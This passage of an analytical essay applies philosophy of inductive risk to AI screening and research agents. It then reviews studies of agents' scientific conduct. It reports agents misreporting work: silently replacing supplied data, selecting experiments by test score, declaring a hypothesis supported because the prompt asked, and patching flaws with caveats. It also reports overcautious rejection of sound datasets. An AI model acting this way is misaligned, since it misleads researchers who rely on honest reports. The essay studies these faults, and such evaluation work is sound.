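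She also considers the suggestion that scientists could estimate the uncertainty in each choice and carry it through to the result, but often they can't. For example, studies of what causes a disease may rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well.

Even a proper scoring rule involves a choice about how much different errors matter. The Brier score is proportional to the average loss of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, if the harms from each user's two possible errors add up to the same total. But suppose every user of the screening system bans a chemical unless the probability that it is harmless is above 0.995. If the true probability is 0.999 and the system reports 0.99, its average Brier penalty rises by less than 0.0001, yet every user wrongly bans the chemical. A developer who knows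 who the users are might therefore choose a score that gives more weight to errors near certainty.

A system that reports probabilities has the advantage of leaving the final decision to its users. But Rudner's argument still partly applies, because the system's developers have already made some of the decisions that affect the result.

### Standards that ignore practical costs

Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that practical consequences must set the standard of evidence. He first replied in 1960, in a paper reprinted as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984). In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, he also opposed the idea that accepting a hypothesis just means acting on it for some purpose.

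Audi's *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982) defends this separation with Rudner's own example. A scientist can accept that a drug is not toxic, plan to test it further, and still refuse to support its general use. The same scientist might take the drug if the alternative were death.

Levi's standard balances the risk of error against the value of an informative answer. As Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, the scientist lists k possible answers to a question and chooses a level of boldness b between 0 and 1. The scientist then rejects every answer whose probability is below b/k and accepts that the truth is among the rest.

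Suppose the screening system gives a chemical a 0.70 probability of being harmless, 0.25 of being harmful only at high doses, and 0.05 of being harmful at low doses too. With these three answers, its conclusion depends on the boldness:

| Boldness | Reject answers below | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | None; all three answers remain possible |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | The chemical is not harmful at low doses |
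| 1 | 0.333 | The chemical is harmless |

The conclusion depends on how the scientist divides up the answers, though not on whether the chemical will go into baby food. With a boldness of 0.12, the system rejects nothing when it considers all three answers, because the cut-off is 0.04. If the question is only whether the chemical is harmful at low doses, there are two answers, so the cut-off rises to 0.06 and the system rules out harm at low doses. Levi accepted this dependence because he thought the question expresses what the scientist wants to know.

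Levi's rule also avoids a paradox that Audi describes. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, accepting every claim with a probability of at least 0.999 means accepting that each ticket will lose, although one must win. Levi's rule rejects a ticket only if its chance of winning is below b/1000, so it rejects none.

Levi's approach is convincing for basic research, where accepting a false claim may harm no one. It is harder to use for screening, because a regulator may treat the word "harmless" as permission to sell the chemical. At the highest boldness, the system would call a chemical harmless even if it had a 0.30 probability of being harmful at some dose. The developer would have to state clearly that the verdict doesn't mean the chemical is safe to use.

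### How costs may influence a conclusion

Scientists can accept Rudner's argument and still limit how values influence their conclusions. Heather Douglas's 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* distinguishes a direct role for values from an indirect one. Values play a direct role when they are reasons for a choice, as when researchers refuse to test a chemical on people because it would be cruel. They play an indirect role when they help determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. Douglas allows the direct role in choosing what to study and which methods are ethical, but only the indirect role in deciding what the evidence shows.

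If the screening system calls a preservative harmless because its manufacturer would otherwise lose money, values have played a direct role where they should not. If the system requires stronger evidence because babies would eat the preservative, values play an indirect role. A developer can test for part of this difference by giving the system the same evidence with different stakes. Once the labels are fixed, changing the stakes may change the verdict but should not change the probability the system assigns.

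The distinction is easy to abuse, though. A manufacturer who wants approval can lower the threshold as far as necessary by claiming that wrongly banning the preservative would be terrible. The expected harm from each kind of error should therefore be on record before anyone sees the results, for the same reason that researchers preregister an analysis.

### Hedged reports

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free science in another way. In *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), he argues that scientists can hedge their claims until no reasonable doubt remains. They can give a range, say that something is possible, or state what follows from an assumption without endorsing it. If a claim is practically certain, the consequences of being wrong about it no longer matter.

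The screening system might report that the chemical has a 0.85 probability of being harmless if borderline growths count as tumours, and 0.96 if they don't. The regulator can then decide which growths should count. This is better than giving one of the numbers without explanation. But if the system reports only a range of 0.85 to 0.96, a regulator with a threshold of 0.9 can't tell what to do.

Hedging every choice would also make a report unmanageable. Ten assumptions with two options each give 1,024 combinations, so someone has to choose which to include, and that choice can reflect values too. Critics of Betz add that people may disagree about when doubt is reasonable because they disagree about the stakes. Betz can reply that scientists and the public already treat many claims as settled, even when the stakes are high.

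Applied to the screening system, the five positions give different specifications:

| Position | Output | Who sets the costs | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudner | A verdict | The scientists who set the standard | Both costs and the threshold |
| Jeffrey | A probability | Each user | The evidence and how it leads to the probability |
| Levi | The answers that remain possible | Nobody; scientists choose the boldness | The list of answers and the boldness |
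| Douglas | A verdict or a probability | Scientists at each step, with open discussion | The costs behind the labels, models and threshold |
| Betz | A range or conditional claims | Each user | The assumptions behind each claim |

### Inductive risk in machine learning

In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung discusses recent work by the philosophers Biddle, Johnson and Nyrup, who use inductive risk to argue that values influence the design of machine learning systems. One of their examples is software that informs parole decisions. Its designers have to balance the risk of keeping a harmless person in prison against the risk of releasing a dangerous one. Dung thinks values matter much less in other projects, such as improving the accuracy of image recognition.

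Dung discusses experimental alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Errors are likely in such a young field, and they can have serious effects because companies may release a system that researchers have called aligned. Wrongly calling a system aligned may often be worse than wrongly calling it misaligned.

The field also relies on what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls mixed claims, factual claims that include a term defined partly by a value judgement. "This training method makes models harmless" is an example, because people disagree about what counts as harm. The claim that a chemical is toxic can be mixed too, since toxicologists have to decide whether a slight, reversible enlargement of the liver is harmful, and they can't settle that question by giving the regulator a probability.

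None of the experimental papers in Dung's overview identifies an assumption as ethical or normative in its abstract. The selection is small, and Dung accepts that only a full review could show how common the omission is. The papers do define their terms for practical purposes, for example by letting paid raters judge harmlessness. Dung objects that they don't say that their results depend on these definitions or what would change under other reasonable ones.

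Disclosing a bad value judgement doesn't make it acceptable, so someone also has to decide which values scientists may use. Some philosophers favour values that the public holds, while others favour values that are ethically correct. Dung would combine these approaches by having researchers and ethicists examine the assumptions, and panels of ordinary citizens discuss them after hearing from experts. Public opinion would count but wouldn't always be decisive. A panel could discuss the 9-to-1 ratio for the baby-food preservative, but it would have no special authority over how to read a liver slide.

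### What the threshold takes from preferences

To the extent that Rudner is right, a full standard of evidence includes a statement of what people value. The regulator's threshold of 0.9 implies that approving one toxic preservative is as bad as banning nine harmless ones. No experiment can establish this, and parents and manufacturers may disagree about it. Applying a scientific norm can therefore require a preference, so Thais and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast between well-articulated scientific norms and unclear human preferences.

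A written threshold keeps a preference about which error is worse separate from the evidence, unlike ordinary preference learning. Suppose two graders both prefer a report that recommends banning a preservative. One thinks the preservative has a 0.8 probability of being harmless but considers a wrong approval nine times as bad as a wrong ban. The other considers the errors equally bad but thinks the probability is only 0.4. Their choices are identical, so a reward model trained on those choices can't separate the first grader's caution from the second's pessimism about the chemical.

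The developer could instead ask people how many harmless preservatives they would ban to keep out one toxic one. If they can't agree, the system can report the ratio at which the decision changes, which is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the preservative is harmless. If p is 0.8, the ratio is 4, so the regulator should approve the preservative only if a wrong approval would be less than four times as bad as a wrong ban.

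## How far today's AI research agents follow scientific norms

A developer would want to know whether agents already follow a norm before writing it into a specification. Several teams tested this in 2025 and 2026 by examining agents' logs, planting faults in their data or asking experts to grade the agents' papers.

### Hypotheses and evidence in agents' logs

Ríos-García and colleagues ran AI agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o (from August 2024), GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). In some domains the agent only had to follow a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while in others it had to discover something hidden. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a small sample of solution, and it could add reagents, measure acidity and test flame colour. Agents came close to the maximum score on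 the simpler procedures, but even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the hardest ion and molecule problems.

A right answer can come from bad reasoning, so the team also analysed 626 logs step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and linked steps that depended on each other. The team then searched these graphs for good and bad patterns, such as a hypothesis with no link to a test, which counts as an untested claim.

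| Pattern | Share of logs that contain it |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| The agent obtained a result and never used it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% |
| The agent checked one hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% |

In one log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and suspected an isopropyl ester. A simulation of that compound predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the experiment showed three. The agent wrote that the molecule wasn't an isopropyl ester, then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer anyway, reasoning that simulations can be wrong. But an isopropyl group always has six of these hydrogens, so the mismatch didn't depend on the simulation's accuracy.

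### Whether a better scaffold or a good start helps

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds won't fix these habits. In their statistical model of which runs succeeded, the language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation. The domain and difficulty of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

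The 1.5% figure is weak evidence about scaffolds in general, because the team compared only two simple ones that differ mainly in how the agent writes its commands. The team deliberately left out more elaborate scaffolds with planning stages or several cooperating agents. The figure also measures only whether answers were correct. The graphs of hypotheses and tests came from just one of the two scaffolds, so they can't show whether the other produced better reasoning.

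The team also tried giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to raise the success rate in building a machine-learning pipeline. In identifying ions or molecules and planning a chemical synthesis, agents improved only if they received all but the last one or two steps. Steps from failed runs hurt performance, and in the ion and molecule tasks, agents that received nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time.

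According to Ríos-García and colleagues, the bad patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. But this experiment measured how often agents got the right answer, which increased when they received these runs. The team also chose the supplied runs because they ended in the right answer, so those runs may have contained the same untested claims and unused results as the others. Testing whether examples of good reasoning help would require supplying runs with well-tested hypotheses and counting the patterns again.

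### Four faults in automated research systems

Luo and colleagues looked for specific violations of scientific method in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. In the experiments, run in 2025, The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, which OpenAI released that January. The team invented a puzzle in which a program must learn a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes. The puzzle could not have been in any model's training data.

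The first test was whether the systems choose easy datasets. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which the team had secretly ranked by difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the difficulty levels until the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset. It then made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels, up from 18%.

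To check whether the systems trained on test data, the team gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A method without access to those labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported much higher scores in several runs, including three scores of 100%. This was because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset, not because it had looked at the test labels, and it didn't always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two of its 20 runs and didn't disclose it either time.

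The third test gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, with data arranged so that one would look better. Neither system favoured that measure. But Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed the two measures, and The AI Scientist v2 often reported measures of its own instead.

The last test examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. A researcher should choose using the training and validation results, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and swapped their test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap and chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

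This fault comes partly from the scaffold, because both systems show the test scores to the component that selects experiments. A developer could prevent that component from using the scores by hiding them. So a scaffold can greatly affect honest reporting even if it has little effect on the number of right answers.

A reader of the finished papers would probably miss these four faults. Across them, an AI grader classified 51% of projects correctly from the paper alone and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Even with the full record, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The team inserted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier to find than natural ones.

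### Newer models and planted problems

Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, tested eight models on 203 tasks from genetics and other life sciences. The oldest was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the newest was GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. The tasks have three levels, which the benchmark scores separately:

| Level | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
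| 1 | 79 | Decide whether a dataset is sound, and deal with any defect | 60.8% |
| 2 | 102 | Analyse data correctly and state the limits of the result | 34.2% |
| 3 | 22 | Propose a new hypothesis from a file of evidence and defend it against AI reviewers | 0.6% |

The problems are realistic. In one level 2 task, the agent must find the parts of the genome that carry a chemical mark known to spread over long stretches. The software's default setting looks for narrow peaks, so it breaks up the long stretches and underestimates how much of the genome carries the mark. The analysis still runs without an error, and the result looks complete.

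Newer models did much better overall. GPT-4.1 scored 39.8 out of 100, compared with 78.1 for GPT-6 Astra, 75.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 75.6 for Claude Opus 5. But the newest models still made two kinds of mistake that matter for a specification.

The eight models often rejected good data. Eight of the level 1 datasets had nothing wrong with them, and the models accepted them in only 19 of 64 attempts. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of the eight and GPT-6 Astra only one. GPT-6 Astra still had the best level 1 score, because sound datasets made up only about a tenth of the tasks and false alarms therefore lowered its score only slightly. A laboratory where most data are sound would find such an agent much less useful than its score suggests. How much less depends on how the laboratory weighs the effort of checking good data against the harm of using bad data, which is the kind of value judgement Rudner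 described.

The models also sometimes noticed problems but drew conclusions that didn't fully reflect them. In 425 level 2 evaluations, the agent received full credit for recognising the planted problem, but in 126 of these (30%) it received only half credit for adjusting its conclusions. The rate was 19% for Claude Opus 5 and 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For example, an agent might note that the tutored pupils had sat an easier test but still state firmly that tutoring works. A norm that only requires agents to report limitations wouldn't prevent this, because the agent did report the limitation. The norm must also require the conclusion to take the limitation into account.

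Good judgement in one field poorly predicted good judgement in another. The models that used the most computing in one field also used the most in the others, but the ranking of models by how well they recognised problems changed considerably between fields. The classifiers trained on EDB-Bio similarly had trouble applying their skill at ranking hypotheses to a new field.

### Asking for a particular result

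People who use research agents sometimes want a particular answer. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they say so in the prompt. The study ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both 2026 models, on survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent analysed the data 20 times to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy.

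With a neutral prompt, the agents behaved much like the human teams. Claude Code tried far more statistical models, about 53 per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. But in all three groups, most estimates were too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

The team then gave the agents the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration. This changed the methods the agents chose but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Human analysts with such views had produced more negative estimates from the same data.

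An open instruction to look for findings that support the hypothesis had a much larger effect. The share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. A careful analyst would use a decision rule, such as counting the hypothesis as supported only if four of six estimates are negative and significant. Claude Code mostly drew its conclusion without a decision rule, rather than adopting a more lenient one.

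Human teams don't follow strict rules when drawing conclusions from their tests either. Across the 73 teams, the share of tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their stated conclusions. Claude Code's 10% under the neutral prompt may therefore reflect more discipline than some people show, but one sentence in the prompt removed that discipline.

When Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for a compelling finding, the request affected which analysis the agents chose, so the estimate they reported was itself misleading. The agents in the immigration study had a fixed hypothesis and a standard set of outcomes, which probably gave them less room to choose an analysis in this way. A specification therefore has to cover both how agents choose an analysis and how they draw conclusions from the estimates.

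A written norm can have some effect, as the added sentence about the 5% significance level did in the experiment on forecasting investment returns. But nobody in that experiment was pressing the agents for a positive result. To test directly whether a norm still works when the user wants it broken, researchers could compare four groups of agents: one given a written norm, one asked for a particular result, one given both and one given neither.

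### Two research projects graded by experts

The most favourable evidence about honesty comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which reviewers found no hidden results and saw the agents drop marketable claims. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing for experiments.

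The original researchers graded the papers as conference submissions and still gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They complained mainly that the agents chose data and experiments on no clear principle and drew conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and then presented the lack of an effect as a finding. A small study can easily miss a real effect. If the tutoring programme were tested on only ten pupils, for example, finding no benefit would be weak evidence that tutoring doesn't work.

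The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own review never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to existing results instead of running better experiments, even though they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Here, the agents stated the limitations but treated stating them as a substitute for fixing them. A reward for caveats could make this worse. The agents in DISCERN failed differently, by leaving known limitations out of their conclusions.

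The experts had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsh. But the agents also failed to meet the technical requirements, including the length limits.

### Why the findings differ

The teams tested different models, gave them different work and looked for different faults:

| Study | Newest model tested | Work | What the team checked |
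|---|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Short tasks with a known answer | How the agent used evidence |
| Luo and colleagues | Models from 2025 | Machine-learning projects | Choice of data, measures and results |
| Huang and colleagues (DISCERN) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Tasks with planted problems | Response to defects and surprises |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (2026) | Analysis of one survey dataset | Effect of the prompt on estimates and conclusions |
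| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Research projects of up to six days | Honesty of the reports and quality of the research |

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. An agent can report every result honestly and still ignore half of them when it forms its conclusion, so the clean logs in the two research projects are compatible with the unused evidence that Ríos-García and colleagues found.

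The age of the models probably explains part of the rest. GPT-4o revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 21% of its logs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a year newer, did so in 41%. If that trend has continued, current models revise their hypotheses more often than the 26% average. But GPT-OSS-120B, which is also newer than GPT-4o, did so in only 13%, and DISCERN provides no evidence that the newest models are reliable. GPT-6 Astra's low acceptance of sound data may even be a side effect of making models more alert to problems.

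The design of the systems matters too. Luo and colleagues studied systems that automatically favoured good test scores, while the agents in the two research projects received repeated criticism from reviewers. Two projects are also too few to show that misreporting is rare. If agents hid results in 30% of projects, there would still be a 49% chance that neither project had hidden results.

### What the graphs count

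The figures from Ríos-García and colleagues depend heavily on how the team counted, so they are not a straightforward measure of how badly agents reason. The team counted a log as containing unused evidence if the agent failed to use even one result. Suppose an agent fails to use each result 5% of the time. A log with five results then has a 23% chance of containing an unused one, and a log with 20 results has a 64% chance. An agent that runs more tests will therefore look worse. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and used its tools most often, left evidence unused in 81% of its logs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

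Under the labelling instructions, every tool output also counts as evidence, apparently including a message confirming that the agent has saved a file. Such messages may help explain why unused evidence was most common in routine tasks (82%) and least common in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Ríos-García and colleagues interpret the high rate across all tasks as a sign that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the problem. It could also mean that routine work produces many outputs that nobody needs to use.

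The labels record only what the agent wrote. A result can influence a model's next step without being mentioned, and the graph will then show it as unused. People also leave such influences unstated, so a fair comparison with them would require chemists to think aloud while solving the same tasks. The main analysis compares the models only with one another.

Human experts who checked the model's labels agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but this is close to what chance would produce. They accepted nearly all of the labels, and two reviewers who each accept 96% of labels at random will agree about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.07. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.85, because one verdict was much more common than the other. But the low kappa still means that the experts hardly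 agreed on which labels were wrong.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In the text of an appendix, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 4% and 1% of their logs, but the figures in the same appendix's table are 41% and 21%. The headline figure of 26% fits the table, so the text is probably out of date.

### A catalogue with a philosophy

Even perfect labels wouldn't make the catalogue neutral, because someone had to decide which patterns are good. Ríos-García and colleagues cite Popper for one of their main good patterns, in which evidence refutes a hypothesis and the scientist replaces it. Their graphs can record a revision only as a link from one hypothesis to another. A Bayesian agent that moves from 60% to 90% confidence in the same hypothesis has learned a lot, but the graph records no change in belief, so the agent is marked down for failing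 to revise. An agent whose first hypothesis was correct is marked down for the same reason.

The catalogue also counts it as a fault if an agent accepts a hypothesis without finding any evidence against it. Popper might agree if the agent never looked for such evidence. But a Bayesian would see nothing wrong with accepting a hypothesis that all the evidence supports.

Scientists are sometimes right to keep a theory that seems to be refuted. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune where the calculations had placed it. They later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's motion, but it didn't exist, and Newton's theory was at fault. Someone who read only the logs of the two investigations up to each proposal would see the same pattern of reasoning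 in both. Norton would say that the difference lies in facts about the planets, which a graph leaves out.

Ríos-García and colleagues seem undecided about a similar case, in which the scientist keeps a hypothesis fixed and repeatedly adjusts the tests. One of their tables lists this pattern as good practice, while the text describes it as a breakdown, a way of rescuing a hypothesis from refutation. It can be either, because a chemist might repeat a test with a cleaner sample to be careful, or keep repeating it until it gives the desired answer.

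Some labels depend on a narrow view of what a test is. In one log, an agent inferred several chemical groups from a spectrum and then measured the molecule's mass. The catalogue labels the inference an untested claim because the agent didn't design an experiment to check for those groups. But the mass rules out many structures, including some that contain those groups, so a Bayesian would count it as evidence about the claim.

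Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, similarly hold that checking conjectures against physical experiments is what sets scientific reasoning apart. They cite the 41.4% and 1.5% figures as support, but this support isn't independent, since two of them also worked on the study that produced those figures. Their standard fits some sciences better than others. A sociologist who studies past immigration can't run the experiment and has to test a hypothesis against existing records.

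### Boldness and surprise in DISCERN

DISCERN's scoring also involves philosophical choices, especially at level 3, where an agent gets full marks only if it proposes a hypothesis that is both new and supported. An agent that gives a good reason for proposing none gets partial credit. Only one evaluation (0.6%) received a perfect score, partly because the scoring treats boldness as part of good science. GPT-6 Astra declined to propose a hypothesis in 19 cases and gave an explicit reason based on the evidence in 14 of them. Under Levi's approach, an agent with a low level of boldness would often do the same.

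Some level 3 files contain results that contradict the agent's stated expectations. A few of these results are real, but for others the team altered a well-established relationship and recalculated the statistics to match. Kimi K3 accepted the evidence and proposed a hypothesis in 92% of the surprising cases, while GPT-6 Astra proposed no hypotheses.

Suppose an agent is 95% confident that a gene raises the risk of a disease, and the altered file is five times as probable if the gene lowers the risk as if it raises it. By Bayes' rule, the agent should still be 79% confident that the gene raises the risk. It would also be right about the real world, since the contrary data are invented. DISCERN gives credit for acknowledging the conflict and the uncertainty. But it also scores whether a hypothesis fits the supplied evidence, so an agent that trusts earlier research more than one surprising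 file may lose marks for a defensible judgement.

### Which findings survive

A finding is more useful for writing a specification if people with different views of science would all call the behaviour a fault.

| Behaviour | Would other philosophies also call it a fault? |
|---|---|
| Replacing the supplied data without saying so | Yes. Bayesians, likelihoodists and error statisticians all need to know what the data are |
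| Changing the verdict because the prompt asks for support | Yes. The request is not evidence about the hypothesis |
| Choosing an experiment by its test score and reporting only that one | Yes. Every camp needs the results that the agent left out |
| Noticing a serious problem but stating the conclusion as if it didn't exist | Yes, though graders may disagree about how much to qualify the conclusion |
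| Rejecting sound data | Usually, but the acceptable rate depends on the costs of each kind of error |
| Never replacing a hypothesis | No. The first one may have been right, or the agent may have changed its confidence by degrees |
| Declining to explain a surprising result | No. It depends on the prior and on how bold the agent should be |

The findings that survive mostly concern what an agent reports and whether its conclusion follows from its results, while those that don't concern how an agent reaches a hypothesis. The log about the isopropyl ester is an exception. The agent's hypothesis contradicted a simple count of hydrogen atoms, so submitting it was unjustified under any theory of evidence.

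Other researchers can check how much the choice of philosophy matters, because Ríos-García and colleagues published their logs and labels. A Bayesian team could add a label for changes in confidence, drop the penalty for keeping a correct hypothesis, and count the patterns again. If GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ignored evidence that should have changed their answers, the criticism of their reasoning would no longer depend on Popper's philosophy of science.

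## Turning norms into instructions and training rewards

A developer can get an agent to follow a chosen norm in several ways. For example, Thais and colleagues suggest a principle for a scientific constitution that conclusions should be traceable to evidence and reasoning. For the tutoring report, this means a reader should be able to trace the claim that tutoring works back to the analyses behind it, including the eleven that found nothing. The table shows how a developer could write this norm for five methods.

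| Method | What the developer writes | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "After each conclusion, name every analysis that bears on it" | Whenever the agent runs |
| Constitution | "Conclusions should be traceable to evidence and reasoning" | In training, when the model revises its own reports |
| Rubric reward | "Does the conclusion follow from all twelve analyses?" | In training, after each finished report |
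| Process reward | "Did the agent have a good reason to drop this model?" | In training, at each step |
| Automatic check | Code that looks in the report for every p-value in the log | In training, or before anyone reads the report |

### A prompt

A prompt is the cheapest method, but the instruction has to compete with the model's habits and with whatever the user wants.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, tested how much a better prompt could achieve. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a machine-learning paper with one figure removed and an hour to reproduce the figure by running the experiment. After every 80 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 read the attempts and a grader's comments and rewrote the prompt. After 24 rounds, the prompt was several pages long, but GPT-5.5 did not score meaningfully better with it. The final prompt describes the rule to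 use the full hour as the most ignored, because agents kept stopping with more than 40 minutes left.

Falck and colleagues conclude that prompting can't achieve what training did. This conclusion is too strong, because they tried only one model and one way of rewriting prompts. The final prompt also describes integrity and disclosure as "largely solved" and attributes most of the remaining losses to unfaithful experiments. Instructions may therefore be enough to make an agent cite its evidence, but not to make it run an experiment that produces good evidence.

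### Training on a constitution

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced constitutional training, which turns written principles into training data. In the first stage, the model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle, and rewrites it. For the tutoring report, the criticism might be that the conclusion rests on one model out of twelve. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace those of the human graders in RLHF, and the rest of the training is the same.

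Bai and colleagues used the method to train a chatbot that human raters judged less harmful than chatbots trained by ordinary RLHF. But too much training made the chatbot add the same reassuring phrases to most of its answers to harmful requests. A research agent could similarly learn to end every paragraph by declaring that the conclusion follows from the evidence.

With this method, the developer doesn't need an expert to mark each report, and the model can continue the behavior when no prompt mentions it. But the critic is the same model as the author, so it misses the same problems. A critic that sees only the finished report also can't detect that eleven analyses are missing, so the developer has to give it the log. Thais and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a scientific constitution improves reasoning or only "surface compliance".

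### What developers ask of general models

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, was a list of principles (Fortune, 2026). The January 2026 version is much longer, at over 35,000 tokens (word fragments). *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that a user had earlier got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite such a document, and that Anthropic confirmed it was part of the model's training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior".

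Anthropic wants Claude to have "high standards of honesty". The January 2026 constitution says Claude's confidence should match the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. The Model Spec has a principle called "Seek the truth together". Its 2025 text says the model should describe the significant views on a disputed question, explain how much support each has, and express uncertainty when this should affect what the user does.

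Suppose the education ministry has declared that tutoring works, but a model finds no effect in the district's data. Under the constitution, the model should state its own view with suitable confidence. Under the Model Spec, it should set out the ministry's position and the contrary evidence, and explain the support for each. Neither document specifies how much one district's data should count against a national review, so the model has to judge that.

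OpenAI explains that most of the Model Spec consists of guidelines that users and developers can override. "Express uncertainty" is one of these guidelines in the version that Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, so the district could ask for a report without caveats and get one. Omitting caveats is reasonable for a speechwriter's assistant, but the developer of a research agent would have to restore the norm in the developer instructions, which rank above the user's.

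A norm may fail in practice even if nobody overrides it. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and the company promises to be open about the differences.

### A rubric for research plans

A rubric reward replaces a general principle with a list of points for a grader to check in each answer. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) used this method to train models to write research plans. A language model went through 6,872 machine-learning papers and extracted from each one a research goal and ten points that a good plan for that goal should cover.

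A frozen copy of the untrained model then graded the plans. A point counted only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as having a well-justified rationale and no overlooked flaws. A plan that satisfied seven of the ten points earned 0.7, and any plan over 750 words lost 1.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons overall and in 72.5% on soundness, which included checking for confounders and rival hypotheses. But they preferred it in only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, so the added rigour made the plans harder to carry out. Nobody ran the experiments, so the study doesn't show that the plans lead to better research.

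Some of the improvement carried over to other fields. A model trained only on medical papers improved its score by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on goals from recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects. Three commercial language models graded these comparisons, and their verdicts on the machine-learning plans agreed only modestly with the human experts' (kappa of about 0.30).

Goel and colleagues also tested which parts of the rubric mattered by training a smaller model, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. Training with the full rubric raised the share of satisfied points from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share reached only 20.9% without the goal-specific points and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training the model to imitate sample plans, with no rubric, lowered the share to 3.4%. A developer who wants traceable conclusions would therefore probably do best to combine the general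 norm with a list of the evidence that matters in each case, such as the twelve regressions.

### A rubric for experiments

A research plan has no results yet, so it can't show whether a model draws conclusions from evidence. Falck and colleagues rewarded whole experiments instead. They trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that directs a larger model as its programmer, to reproduce 242 figures from machine-learning papers. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each figure without seeing the figure itself. A grader based on GPT-5.5 then scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria:

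- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and computing power
- scientific integrity, which includes following the rules and not cheating

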